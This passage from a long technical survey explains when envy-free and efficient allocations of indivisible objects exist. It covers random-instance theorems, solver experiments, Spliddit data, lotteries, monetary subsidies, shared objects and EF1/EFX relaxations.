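| Two agents' bundles in one allocation | None | At most 5α^(19/18) |
| One agent's bundles in two allocations | About q/n | At most α² plus a small error |

By the first bound, if an agent's own bundle is in its top tier, any given other bundle is also in that tier with probability at most 5α^(1/18). The probability that a single allocation is good is therefore close to αⁿ. By the second bound, the probability that two allocations are both good is close to α²ⁿ, as it would be if the two events were independent. Manurangsi came up with the top tiers and the link to graphs, and the AI model Gemini found the proofs of both bounds.

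The probability that no envy-free allocation exists is therefore at most of order n²/m^(1/180). The exponent is so small because α^(1/18) is about m^(−1/180). With the constant of 30 in the proof, the bound for three agents is below 1 only when there are more than 10⁴³⁷ objects. Manurangsi did not try to improve the exponent because he preferred a simple proof.

When the number of agents also grows, the theorem requires m to grow faster than n³⁶⁰, whereas the birthday example only rules out m up to the order of n². It is not known whether anything above n² is enough for arbitrary values, as it is for order-consistent ones. Better constants alone will not settle this, because the error in the second bound is at least of the order of α/m, and the proof works only if this error is much smaller than α/n³. The method therefore cannot work with fewer than about n³ objects.

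### Why these theorems do not provide efficiency

None of these theorems covers efficiency. But for two agents with additive values, we saw earlier that improving trades preserve envy-freeness. An allocation that is both envy-free and efficient therefore exists with the probability given by the two-agent theorem, whatever the starting values. In other cases, a trade can raise an agent's value for its own bundle but raise its value for another agent's bundle even more, as when reuniting two pairs of matching objects made one of the two agents envious.

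Good allocations have the same weakness. If agents trade from a good allocation to another allocation with q objects each, every agent's own bundle stays in its top tier. But another agent's new bundle may also be in that tier, and the agent may prefer it to its own. For additive agents with at least three objects each, counting near-favourites ruled this out, because hardly any two agents valued the same small bundle that highly. Here the top tier contains a fraction m^(−1/10) of all bundles, which is far too many for such a count to work.

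No theorem about arbitrary starting functions could guarantee efficiency as well as envy-freeness. Suppose two agents share ten objects, and each values any bundle of six or more at 1 and any smaller bundle at 0. If they don't get five each, one agent has at least six and the other is envious. If they do, both have value 0, and moving one object would raise one agent's value to 1 without lowering the other's. So every envy-free allocation is wasteful, and renaming the objects changes nothing because the values depend only on how many objects an agent gets. The same happens with m objects and n agents who each need more than m/n of them, whenever m is a multiple of n. These values are order-consistent, so the round-robin theorem cannot be extended to efficiency either.

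Relaxing efficiency by a constant factor does not help. Inamdar and colleagues point out that when two agents need the same pair of objects, every envy-free allocation is worth 0 to both, and 0 times any factor is still 0.

Complements do not always cause this conflict. If each agent needs one particular pair of objects, we can give agents their pairs one at a time until no remaining agent's pair is fully available, then give any leftover objects to an agent who missed out. The result is efficient. It is also envy-free if no two agents need the same pair, because no one else's bundle contains the pair of an agent who missed out. With 100 agents and 10,000 objects, two agents need the same pair in about one in 10,000 instances. When agents wanted single objects, two of them wanted the same one in 39% of instances.

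When objects are substitutes, envy-freeness and efficiency can also be either compatible or in conflict. With the functions that Benadè and colleagues built from lists of preferred halves, an allocation that gives two agents their preferred halves is efficient as well as envy-free, since one agent can gain only by taking more than half of the objects, which makes the other worse off. But *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) gives an example with two agents and six objects in which every efficient allocation leaves one agent envious, even after any one object is removed from the other's bundle. The agents' value functions are identical except that two objects are swapped. If both agents start with the same one of these functions, renaming the objects at random for each agent produces this conflict with probability at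 least 1/360.

Neither Benadè and colleagues nor Manurangsi determines which restrictions on values would make an envy-free and efficient allocation likely. *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations* (Cole and Tao, 2019) guarantees both properties for any values, even when objects are complements, but only for a lottery over allocations, judged before the draw.

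## How often both can be met in simulated and real disputes

The theorems about random instances describe what happens as the numbers of agents and objects grow, and their constants are too loose to help with a dispute over eight heirlooms. For small numbers, researchers have generated many instances and counted how many have an envy-free allocation. A few have done the same for divisions that people submitted to a website. Most of these counts cover only envy-freeness, not waste.

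### Ten agents and up to thirty objects

Dickerson and colleagues checked their theorems by simulating ten agents who share between 10 and 30 objects, with at least 160 runs per experiment. They drew the agents' values for the objects in two ways. The first method drew every value uniformly between 0 and 1. The second varied each agent's value around a base value for the object, as in the earlier example of agents who tend to agree about quality.

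For each instance, a solver then looked for an envy-free allocation. It used one yes-or-no variable for each pair of an agent and an object, or 300 variables for 30 objects. The constraints were that every object goes to exactly one agent and that no agent envies any of the other nine. Unlike a fixed rule such as round robin, a search that finishes either finds an envy-free allocation or proves that none exists.

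Dickerson and colleagues plot the shares as a curve and do not print them, but shared favourites set a ceiling on the first part of it. Since n agents with k different favourites need at least 2n − k objects, ten agents with 12 objects can avoid envy only if they have at least eight different favourites. For uniform values, the ceilings are:

| Objects | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
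| Largest possible share of instances with an envy-free allocation | 0.04% | 3.6% | 30% | 74% | 96% |

When agents partly agree about quality, they share favourites more often, so the ceilings are lower.

For groups of three to ten agents, Dickerson and colleagues also recorded the smallest number of objects at which at least 99% of instances had an envy-free allocation. The curves they fitted to these numbers give about eight objects for three agents and 19 for ten. For ten agents, the share of instances with an envy-free allocation rises from almost zero to about 99% between about 11 and 19 objects. The fitted curves are unreliable for much larger groups because they grow like n/log n, so beyond about 200 agents they fall below the 1.3n objects that avoiding envy requires.

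Leftover objects are also less of an obstacle to envy-freeness in small groups. If ten agents share 25 objects, five of them get two and five get three. There are then only 25 comparisons between a small bundle and a large one, and the chance that none of them creates envy can be as high as 1%. There are more than 10²² ways to make such a division, so the counting argument that rules out envy-free allocations for 1,000 agents and 2,500 objects does not rule them out here.

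### Why the search is slowest near the change

As objects were added, the solver's median running time rose steeply and then fell, peaking where envy-free allocations existed in a small but not negligible share of instances. At the peak, instances with ten agents took thousands of seconds, while those with six took only seconds. The peak was more pronounced when Dickerson and colleagues tried a second formulation, which minimises the largest envy between any two agents.

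Many search problems behave this way. When a problem has many solutions, the solver soon finds one. When it has no solution for a simple reason, the solver soon finds the contradiction. For example, if ten agents share 11 objects and several of them have the same favourite, a few constraints prove that no allocation works. Near the change from one case to the other, the search takes longer because solutions are rare or absent, but many partial allocations look promising until the solver has placed most of the objects.

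Instances without an envy-free allocation cause most of the peak. For these, the solver has to rule out every allocation, and each added object multiplies the number of allocations by ten. Such instances become harder as objects are added, but they also become rarer. Once most instances have an envy-free allocation, the median reflects the easier task of finding one.

None of these runs required the allocation to be efficient. In some of them, the solver looked for the envy-free allocation with the largest sum of values, but even that allocation can be inefficient. In the earlier example with two x's, two w's and one z, the solver would return an allocation worth 130 in total, although two agents could trade and raise the total to 150, leaving the third envious. Any improvement on the solver's choice has a larger sum, so it must create envy, but the solver does not check whether such an improvement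 exists. The plotted shares are therefore upper limits on how often both requirements can be met. Bai and Gölz's experiments suggest that the true shares are only slightly lower for random values, because an efficient rule avoided envy even with few objects.

### Two people who rank the objects

For two people, the shares can be counted exactly instead of estimated by sampling. Brams, Kilgour and Klamler assume that both people rank an even number of objects and that all rankings are equally likely. They use the strict standard of necessary envy-freeness. According to a test that Brams and colleagues give, two people can meet this standard exactly when their sets of top k objects differ for every odd k. Two people can trade from a division that meets it to an efficient one without creating envy, so the shares below apply to both requirements together.

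Two agents dividing two objects can avoid both envy and waste if they prefer different objects, because each can have their favourite. If they prefer the same object, whoever doesn't get it is envious. When each agent is equally likely to prefer either object, the probability that both conditions can be met is ½.

Suppose agent 1 ranks four objects a, b, c, d, from best to worst. Agent 2 has 24 possible rankings. Six put a first, so the agents share a favourite, and six put d last, so they share their top three. Either overlap rules out an envy-free division. Two rankings have both, so 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 rankings allow no envy-free division and the other 14 allow at least one. Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2021), in *Two-Person Fair Division of Indivisible Items when Envy-Freeness Is Impossible*, report the same number and add that 12 of the 14 allow exactly one envy-free division and two allow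 two. Those two rankings put d first and a last.

Brams and colleagues find such a division by having each agent take its favourite remaining object as long as the two want different ones. Suppose agent 2 ranks the objects b, c, d, a. Agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, and then both want c. If agent 2 gets c and agent 1 gets d, agent 1 may be envious, because it prefers both of agent 2's objects to d. If agent 1 gets c and agent 2 gets d, neither is envious.

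The procedure fails only if neither way of settling such a tie works. Suppose each agent already has t objects. Giving the disputed object to agent 2 fails only if agent 1 prefers all t + 1 of agent 2's objects to its own next choice. Agent 1 also prefers its own t objects to that choice, so these 2t + 1 objects are its top 2t + 1. If giving the object to agent 1 fails too, the same objects are agent 2's top 2t + 1, and no envy-free division exists.

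The condition also makes it possible to count larger cases. For six objects, sorting the failing rankings by the smallest odd k at which the top-k sets coincide gives 120 for k = 1, 24 for k = 3 and 88 for k = 5. The other 488 of the 720 rankings satisfy the condition.

| Objects | Possible rankings for agent 2 | With an envy-free and efficient division | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
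| 4 | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| 6 | 720 | 488 | 68% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 30,224 | 75% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2,901,440 | 80% |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 399,499,904 | 83% |

When there are m objects and m is at least eight, the share of failures is very close to 2/m. Nearly all failures occur because the agents have the same favourite or the same least favourite object, each of which has probability 1/m.

The average number of envy-free divisions makes them seem more widely available than they are. If each agent gets h objects, a randomly chosen division is envy-free for one agent with probability 1/(h + 1), and for both with probability 1/(h + 1)². Twelve objects have 924 even divisions, so on average about 19 of them are envy-free, but one in six pairs of rankings has none.

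In *Two-player fair division of indivisible items*, Kilgour and Vetschera (2018) also examine every possible instance with up to twelve objects. They run eleven division procedures on each instance and compare the results with all possible allocations, so they can look for good allocations that every procedure misses.

These shares are minimums when agents have numerical values and all rankings are equally likely. Two agents with identical rankings always fail the test, but if both value four objects at 4, 3, 2 and 1, one can take the first and last objects and the other the middle two, without envy or waste.

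### Divisions submitted to Spliddit

Spliddit is a nonprofit website where people enter the objects they want to divide and spread a fixed number of points over them. The figure most often quoted from it is that 93% of the 401 instances with at least three times as many objects as agents have an envy-free allocation. Bai and colleagues reported it, citing a personal communication from the computer scientist Nisarg Shah. Of the more than 4,300 instances submitted by July 2021, 71% had an envy-free allocation, so the share among those with fewer than three objects per agent was about 69%.

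Both figures concern envy-freeness only. The best evidence on efficiency comes from *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019). The paper tests two rules on the 914 of 2,212 Spliddit instances that had at least as many objects as agents and no values of zero. Both rules always produce efficient allocations in these instances. One is maximum Nash welfare, and the other, *leximin*, makes the lowest value as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

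| Rule | Envy-free in 914 Spliddit instances | Envy-free in 1,000 simulated instances |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare | 46% | 90% |
| Leximin | 55% | 98% |

At least 55% of the 914 instances therefore have an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient. The true share may be higher, since either rule can fail to find such an allocation when one exists. The 71% figure for envy-freeness alone comes from a larger and later collection, so it is only a rough upper limit.

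Leximin has an advantage here because everybody has the same number of points. If some allocation gives each of n agents at least 1/n of the points, the leximin allocation does so too. Maximum Nash welfare can fail to do this, as in the earlier example where agent 1 valued four objects at 9, 4, 4 and 1.

The simulated instances were easier. They had five agents and 20 objects, or four objects per agent, while more than 80% of the Spliddit instances had three agents and six objects. The simulated values also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 31% of the average, so hardly any agent valued one object more than several others combined.

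Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi estimate that in about half of the two-person disputes among their 391 Spliddit instances, some fractionally efficient allocation gives each person at least half of their points without splitting any object, so neither envies the other. Plain efficiency is a weaker requirement, so the share of these disputes with an envy-free and efficient allocation must be at least as large.

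### From these samples to other disputes

People who divide an estate usually agree more than random agents do. If both heirs want the house most, the ranking test fails however many other objects there are. With twelve objects, two random rankings have the same favourite in only one case in twelve. The Spliddit data are consistent with this. In the simulations by Dickerson and colleagues, three objects per agent were more than enough for envy-free allocations to exist in 99% of instances, but 7% of the comparable Spliddit instances had none. For two people, the Spliddit estimate of about half is also below the 68% for random rankings of six objects, though part of the gap may arise because the Spliddit estimate requires fractional efficiency.

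Fixing the number of points does not affect whether an allocation is envy-free or efficient, or which allocations maximize Nash welfare, because rescaling an agent's values changes none of these. It does affect leximin, which compares values between agents, so the 55% applies to that rule only when everyone has equal points. Users also reported their own values, and some may have misstated them to get more.

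A more serious concern is who uses the site. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi note that Spliddit has a demo mode, which suggests an instance that visitors can then change. By February 2017, the database held only 430 instances that users had created themselves. The demo mode may also explain why so many of the instances Freeman and colleagues studied had three agents and six objects, though they do not discuss it. Bai and colleagues do not report whether the 4,300 instances include demos. People may also settle easy disputes without using the site, which would make the real disputes on it harder than average.

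People may prefer another allocation even when an envy-free one exists. Freeman and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, in which people had a limited time to agree on how to divide indivisible objects. The participants chose efficient divisions that gave everyone equal value far more often than envy-free ones.

The figures are also old, and Garg and colleagues still relied on the 2021 numbers in December 2025. *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (2026) uses 3,619 Spliddit instances with two or three agents and at most nine objects, but it measures how much value an allocation method loses, not how often envy-free allocations exist. It finds similar patterns in the Spliddit data and in artificial distributions, and states that even this sample may be too small for accurate results.

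## Lotteries, money and a few shared objects

No rule that only hands out whole objects can avoid both envy and waste in every instance, but a lottery, money or shared ownership can make it possible. An earlier example shows how. It has two x's, two w's and one z, and the agents value each object as follows:

| | Each x | Each w | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
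| Agent 3 | 20 | 1 | 30 |

Every envy-free allocation gives values of 50, 50 and 30, but agents 1 and 2 could both gain from a trade that would make agent 3 envious.

Suppose instead that agent 2 always gets both w's, agent 3 always gets z, and a lottery gives agent 3 one of the x's with probability 1/4. Agent 1 gets the rest. The agents' expected values are 52.5, 60 and 35, all higher than in the envy-free allocations. Agent 3 also values agent 1's prospects at 35, so it does not envy agent 1. With money, agent 1 can keep both x's if agent 3 receives a payment of 10. With shared ownership, agent 3 gets z and a quarter of one x.

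### Before and after the draw

A lottery assigns a probability to each allocation. Economists can judge it before the draw (*ex ante*), by the value each agent expects, or after the draw (*ex post*), by the allocation that results. If two agents want one object and toss a coin for it, neither envies the other before the toss because their chances are equal, but the loser envies the winner afterwards.

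In the example with the x's, somebody is envious after every draw. Three times out of four it is agent 3. Otherwise it is agent 1, which has a single x that it values at 30 and prefers agent 2's two w's, which it values at 40.

An efficient lottery, by contrast, never produces a wasteful allocation. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery raises one agent's expected value without lowering another's. If an efficient lottery could produce a wasteful allocation, replacing that allocation with one that is better for some agent and worse for none would improve the lottery, contradicting its efficiency.

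When values are additive, a 25% chance of an object has the same expected value as a quarter of it. The organiser can therefore create a suitable lottery by taking the shares from an equal-budget market for divisible goods and using them as probabilities, drawing lots for each object separately.

Separate draws do not work if each agent must get exactly one object, such as a room, because someone might win two. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser solved this case in 1979 with a market in probabilities. Agents with equal budgets buy chances of getting each object, and each agent's chances must add up to 1. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value rooms a, b and c at 10, 4 and 0, and agent 3 values them at 10, 8 and 0. If each budget is 1 and the prices are 2, 1 and 0, agents 1 and 2 each buy a 50% chance of room a and a 50% chance of room c, and agent 3 buys room b outright. Their expected values are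 5, 5 and 8, compared with 4.67, 4.67 and 6 if all three drew lots for the rooms.

The organiser can always turn such a table of probabilities into a lottery in which everyone gets one room, by a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann. Vakarova (2026) notes in *Existence and Optimality of Envy-Free random allocations* that this step depends on each agent getting at most one object.

### Lotteries over bundles

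Cole and Tao give an example in which a market in probabilities fails. There are three objects. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each need a different pair, which they value at 1, and agent 4 values each object at 1. With budgets of 1, supply can match demand only if each object costs 4/3. A pair then costs 8/3, so agents 1, 2 and 3 each buy a 3/8 chance of their pair. But any two pairs share an object, so at most one of these agents can get its pair, and their chances cannot add up to 9/8.

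An envy-free and efficient lottery still exists. It gives agents 1, 2 and 3 each their pair with probability 1/3, and agent 4 gets the remaining object. Cole and Tao's theorem guarantees such a lottery for any values, including negative ones for chores. It requires only that swapping any two agents' bundles in a permitted allocation gives another permitted allocation.

This condition fails if two people want a hunting rifle and only one has a licence. Efficiency then requires always giving the rifle to the licence holder, so the other person envies them. An agent's value must also not depend on who holds the other bundles. In Cole and Tao's example, students care about the balance of men and women at their university, and the method can rule out envy among the men and among the women, but not between the two groups.

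If each agent has a positive weight, any lottery that maximizes the weighted sum of expected values is efficient. The remaining step in the proof is to find weights for which one of these lotteries is also envy-free. Suppose two agents value a single object at 150 and 100. With equal weights, the first agent always gets it. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, both weighted values are 60, so every lottery over who gets the object has the same weighted sum, including a fair coin toss, which is envy-free.

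For the general case, Cole and Tao define a rule for adjusting the weights. If anyone is envious, the rule lowers the weight of every agent who envies nobody. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some combination of weights and lottery stays the same under this rule. Nobody is envious at that combination. In an efficient lottery, envy cannot run in a circle, because each agent in the circle could take the prospects of the agent they envy and all would gain. At least one agent therefore envies nobody, and if another agent were envious, the rule would lower the first agent's weight and the combination would change.

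The rule also has to keep every weight above a small positive minimum, which might stop a weight from falling. But no agent envies another whose weight is tiny compared with its own, because if it did, swapping their bundles would raise the weighted sum. So the agents with larger weights can envy only each other, and one of them envies nobody. That agent's weight is above the minimum, so it can fall.

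An envy-free and efficient lottery can still seem unfair. In the example with three pairs, another such lottery gives agents 1 and 2 their pairs half the time each and never gives agent 3 anything. Agent 3 is not envious because nobody ever holds the pair it needs. Cole and Tao acknowledge that this looks less fair than equal chances.

Finding a suitable lottery can also take a lot of communication. Cole and Tao prove that even two agents whose values have diminishing returns may have to exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objects. In their proof, the agents care which half of the objects they get, and there are about 69 billion ways to split 40 objects in half.

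Agents have much less to report when there is a short list of permitted ways to bundle the objects. Caragiannis, Hansen and Rathi (2023), in *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries*, show that finding an envy-free and efficient lottery is then in PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument like the walk through rooms in Sperner's lemma. For a fixed number of agents, they give a polynomial-time algorithm. Finding the envy-free and efficient lottery with the largest total expected value is NP-hard.

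Vakarova extends the existence result to settings with infinitely many allocations, such as airport slots over an unlimited future. The extension also covers cautious agents, who may judge a lottery by the worst of several possible valuations. The proof colours each combination of weights by an agent who envies nobody and then applies Sperner's lemma, much as in the proof that equalising multipliers exist.

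This more general result guarantees only *weak efficiency*, meaning that no other lottery is better for every agent. If one agent wants nothing, throwing all the objects away is weakly efficient and envy-free, since no change can help that agent. Cole and Tao explain that their proof does not carry over to infinitely many allocations because a swap could then bring one agent an arbitrarily small gain compared with the other's loss. Some weights might therefore have to be zero.

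### Limiting envy after the draw

Lotteries that give agents the same chances can lead to very different allocations. In *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, Aziz gives the example of two agents who both prefer object a to b and b to c. They could toss a coin to decide who gets all three objects, or to decide who gets a and who gets b and c. Each agent has a 50% chance of getting each object under both methods, but only the first leaves someone with nothing.

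Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish showed in 2020 that when agents have additive values, there is always a lottery that is envy-free before the draw and leaves only envy that would disappear if one suitable object were removed from the envied bundle.

Aziz achieves the same with a simpler method, in which agents "eat" their favourite remaining objects at equal speed. The fraction of an object that an agent eats is its chance of getting that object. Suppose agent 1 values objects a, b, c and d at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 4, 2, 3 and 1. Each eats half of a, then agent 1 eats b while agent 2 eats c, and finally each eats half of d. A coin toss can produce these chances. On heads, agent 1 gets a and b and agent 2 gets c and d. On tails, agent 1 gets b and d and agent 2 gets a and c. On heads, agent 2 values its own bundle at 4 and agent 1's at 6, but would value agent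 1's at only 2 if a were removed.

The method uses only the agents' rankings, and its lottery is envy-free before the draw for any additive values consistent with those rankings. Aziz proves that no method can always combine this stronger guarantee with efficiency before the draw. No method can always combine it with both efficiency and limited envy after the draw, either.

### Paying agents who would be envious

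Payments require values measured in money. If agent i receives the bundle Aᵢ and a payment pᵢ, its total value is vᵢ(Aᵢ) + pᵢ, and it compares this with vᵢ(Aₖ) + pₖ for every other agent k. This assumes that money is worth the same to everyone, so the agents' values now share one scale.

Amanatidis and colleagues describe an example by Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah in which two agents value an object at 150 and 100. If the first agent gets it, paying the second anything from 100 to 150 removes all envy. If the second agent gets it, the first needs at least 150 to avoid envy, but the second would rather have that payment than the object.

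Economists first studied the case of one object per agent. *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* (Brustle, Dippel and colleagues, 2019) summarises this work. Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1983) showed that an envy-free and efficient allocation exists under certain conditions. Eric Maskin (1987) showed that enough money always makes an envy-free allocation possible, and that with n agents a total of n − 1 is enough if no object is worth more than 1 to anyone. Ahmet Alkan, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale (1991) allowed undesirable objects and unequal numbers of objects and agents, adding empty objects or imaginary people to make the numbers match.

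The same theory applies to sharing rent, because adding the same amount to everyone's payment doesn't change which room anyone prefers at those prices. If one housemate would pay up to 300 more for the larger room and the other up to 100 more, the first should get it and pay between 100 and 300 more than the other. With a total rent of 1,000, the first could pay 600 and the second 400.

Halpern and Shah extended the theory to bundles in 2019. They proved that payments can make an allocation envy-free if and only if no reassignment of the same bundles among the agents raises the total value. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If nobody is envious, agent i's gain in value from taking k's bundle is at most pᵢ − pₖ, where pᵢ is the payment agent i receives. Summing these bounds over a reassignment cancels the payments, so the total gain is at most zero.

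For the other direction, let i's envy of k be vᵢ(Aₖ) − vᵢ(Aᵢ), which may be negative. If no reassignment of the bundles raises the total value, the envies around any loop of agents add up to at most zero. The organiser can then pay each agent the largest sum of envies along any chain starting with that agent, or nothing if no sum is positive. Agent i's payment is at least its envy of k plus k's payment, so i does not envy k once payments are included.

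Allocation R from the first section shows why payments depend on the whole chain. It gives w and x to agent 1, z to agent 2 and y to agent 3. Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 15 and its own at 10, so it needs a payment of 5. Agent 3 values y and z equally, so that payment makes it envy agent 2, and it needs 5 as well.

The agents can fund the payments themselves. If the organiser reduces all three payments by 10/3, agent 1 pays 3.33 and the others receive 1.67 each. The agents then have values of 12.67, 11.67 and 11.67, compared with 12, 10 and 10 under P, the envy-free but wasteful allocation of the same objects.

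With money, an outcome is efficient only if the total value of the objects is as large as possible. Otherwise the agents could move objects to those who value them more and use payments to share the gain. An allocation with the largest total value also satisfies Halpern and Shah's condition, because reassigning its bundles produces another allocation, whose total value cannot be larger. So with enough money, envy-freeness and efficiency are always compatible, even for agents whose values are not additive. If values are additive, the organiser can easily compute such an outcome by giving each object to the agent who values it most and working out the payments from the chains.

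### How much money it takes

If n agents all value a single object at 1, each of the n − 1 agents who miss out needs a payment of 1 to avoid envy, so a total of n − 1 is sometimes necessary. After tests on more than 100,000 simulated instances and more than 3,000 real ones, Halpern and Shah conjectured that this total is always enough if values are additive and no object is worth more than 1. Brustle and colleagues proved this and showed that no agent needs more than 1.

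Their method hands out the objects in rounds, giving each agent one object per round so that the round's total value is as large as possible. Reassigning the final bundles among the agents also reassigns the objects within each round, so it cannot raise the total value. Halpern and Shah's condition therefore holds.

The resulting allocation may be wasteful, because the numbers of objects the agents receive differ by at most one. If agent 1 wants only object a, and agent 2 wants b, c and d, agent 1 gets an object that only agent 2 wants.

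An efficient outcome can require a much larger subsidy. Suppose agent 1 values each of 100 objects at 1 and agent 2 values each at 0.99. Efficiency with money requires giving everything to agent 1, and agent 2 then needs a subsidy of 99. An even split needs no subsidy, but its total value is 0.5 lower. If the agents have cash, agent 1 can take all the objects and pay agent 2 between 49.5 and 50. Without such payments, removing envy from an allocation that meets Halpern and Shah's condition can require a subsidy of up to (n − 1)m.

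According to *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* (2021), Halpern and Shah showed that if every value is 0 or 1, an allocation that maximizes Nash welfare can be made envy-free with a subsidy of at most 1 per agent. The allocation is also efficient, because it gives every object that somebody wants to someone who wants it, which makes the total value as large as possible.

Other bounds cover envy-freeness alone:

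- If values are not additive but no object adds more than 1 to a bundle or makes it worse, Brustle and colleagues show that 2(n − 1) per agent is enough, however many objects there are. *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (2026) gives the first bound on the total for such values that grows more slowly than n² for every number of agents.
- If some objects are chores and values are additive, 1 per agent is still enough when every value lies between −1 and 1, as Aziz, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Division with Indivisible Goods, Chores, and Cake*.
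- If objects arrive one at a time, the total can reach n(n − 1)/2 even when every value is 0 or 1, as *Online Fair Division With Subsidy* (2025) proves. That is 45 for ten agents, instead of 9.

Finding the smallest subsidy that removes envy is NP-hard, because this subsidy is zero exactly when an envy-free allocation exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Caragiannis and Ioannidis (2020), in *Computing envy-freeable allocations with limited subsidies*, show how to approximate the smallest subsidy as closely as desired for a fixed number of agents. They also prove that approximating it is hard when the number of agents can grow.

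### The typical subsidy in random instances

The bound of n − 1 is for the worst case. The table combines the earlier estimate for leftover objects with Wu's estimates for other numbers of objects. The estimates apply to the symmetric model when the ratio of objects to agents stays bounded, and they are in units of the highest possible value of an object. The last column applies the formulas to 1,000 agents, where the errors can still be large.

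| Number of objects | Smallest subsidy for n agents | For 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| m, fewer than n | About n − m | 600 for 400 objects |
| Exactly n | Of the order of log n (about ½ ln n for uniform values) | 3.5 |
| 2n, 3n and so on | Usually none | 0 for 3,000 objects |
| A multiple of n, plus a remainder r | About n − r | 500 for 2,500 objects, 999 for 3,001 |

A single extra object is so expensive because each payment makes others necessary. With 3,001 objects, someone must have at least four. A few agents value those four objects at nearly 1 each, so if they have only three objects, they need a payment of nearly 1 to avoid envy. Other agents who value those agents' three objects highly would then envy the objects plus the payment, so they need almost as much. In large instances, this continues until almost everyone with three objects receives nearly 1.

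These amounts remove envy but do not guarantee efficiency. Wu's method for leftover objects fixes bundles of nearly equal size without using the agents' values, then finds the best way to assign the bundles.

With exactly n objects, the cheapest solution is usually to give each agent one object so that the total value is as large as possible. Without further payments, no reallocation of the objects improves on this, because every agent would still need at least one object and no other one-to-one assignment has a larger total value.

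Efficiency with money requires a far larger subsidy in this case. If each object goes to the agent who values it most, about 37% of the agents get nothing. To prevent envy, each of them must be paid at least its value for its favorite object, which is nearly 1. For 1,000 agents the subsidy is therefore at least about 367, compared with about 3.5.

### Sharing at most n − 1 objects

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi argue that lotteries and approximate fairness do not suit very valuable objects. If two siblings inherit three houses, neither is likely to accept a lottery that gives one sibling two houses and the other only one. The siblings could own one house jointly, but joint ownership is inconvenient, so Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi look for divisions that share as few objects as possible. They prove that n agents with additive values always have an envy-free and fractionally efficient division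 with at most n − 1 shared objects, even if some objects are chores.

The proof for desirable objects starts from an equal-budget market, which may split many objects. It links each agent to every object the agent owns a part of. If the links form a loop, the agents in it can trade shares around the loop without changing anyone's value, until one agent has no share left in one of the objects and a link disappears. For example, two agents who each own half of each of two cottages that they value equally can swap halves so that each owns one cottage. The trades also leave the cost of every bundle unchanged, so the division remains envy-free.

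When no loops are left, the n agents and m objects have at most n + m − 1 links between them. Each object has at least one owner, which accounts for m links and leaves at most n − 1 for additional owners. An object with three owners uses two of these.

Some instances require n − 1 shared objects. If n agents divide n − 1 identical objects without envy or waste, each agent must get exactly (n − 1)/n of an object. This is less than a whole object, so no agent can own one outright and every object must be shared.

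For two agents, one shared object is always enough. In an earlier example with no envy-free allocation, agent 1 valued objects a, b, c and d at 5, 8, 7 and 1, and agent 2 valued them at 4, 7, 8 and 2. The ratio of agent 1's value to agent 2's is highest for a, followed by b, c and d, so a fractionally efficient division gives agent 1 objects in that order. Each agent needs 10.5 of its 21 points to avoid envy. Agent 1 has only 5 with a alone, but if it gets both a and b, it has 13 and agent 2 has only 10, so the agents must share b.

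They therefore have to share b. If agent 1's share of b is s, agent 1 has 5 + 8s and agent 2 has 10 + 7(1 − s). Both have at least 10.5 if s is between 11/16 and 13/14. With s = 0.8, each agent has 11.4. If b is a holiday cottage, agent 1 could use it for 292 days a year and agent 2 for 73.

Many real disputes need less sharing than the theorem allows. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi found that fewer than 20% of the Spliddit instances with three agents required two sharings, and fewer than 5% of those with four agents required three.

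The theorem assumes that a fraction of an object is worth that fraction of its value, which may be true of a cottage but not of the community hall in an earlier example. Shares can also serve as probabilities, so with additive values, a lottery that is envy-free and efficient before the draw needs to leave at most n − 1 objects to chance. The agents can receive the rest outright.

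## Weaker forms of envy-freeness combined with efficiency

Agents who don't want to use lotteries, payments or shared ownership can still allocate the objects whole if they accept a small amount of envy.

### Leaving one object out of the comparison

An allocation is *envy-free up to one object* (EF1) if, whenever agent i envies agent j, ignoring some one object in j's bundle would end the envy. It is *envy-free up to any object* (EFX) if ignoring any single object in j's bundle would end the envy, even the one that i values least. EF1 requires vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for at least one object g in Aⱼ, and EFX requires it for every g. Agent j keeps the object, which is ignored only when i compares the bundles.

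Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, give an example that separates EF1 from EFX:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Each agent values a at 5 of its 9 points, so whoever does not get a has at most 4, and no allocation is envy-free. Suppose agent 1 gets a and b, and agent 2 gets c. Agent 2 values its own bundle at 3 and the other at 6. The allocation is EF1 because the other bundle would be worth only 1 to agent 2 without a, but it is not EFX because that bundle would still be worth 5 without b. If agent 1 instead gets only a and agent 2 gets b and c, agent 2 has 4 and still prefers a. This allocation is EFX because removing a leaves an empty bundle, and it is also efficient.

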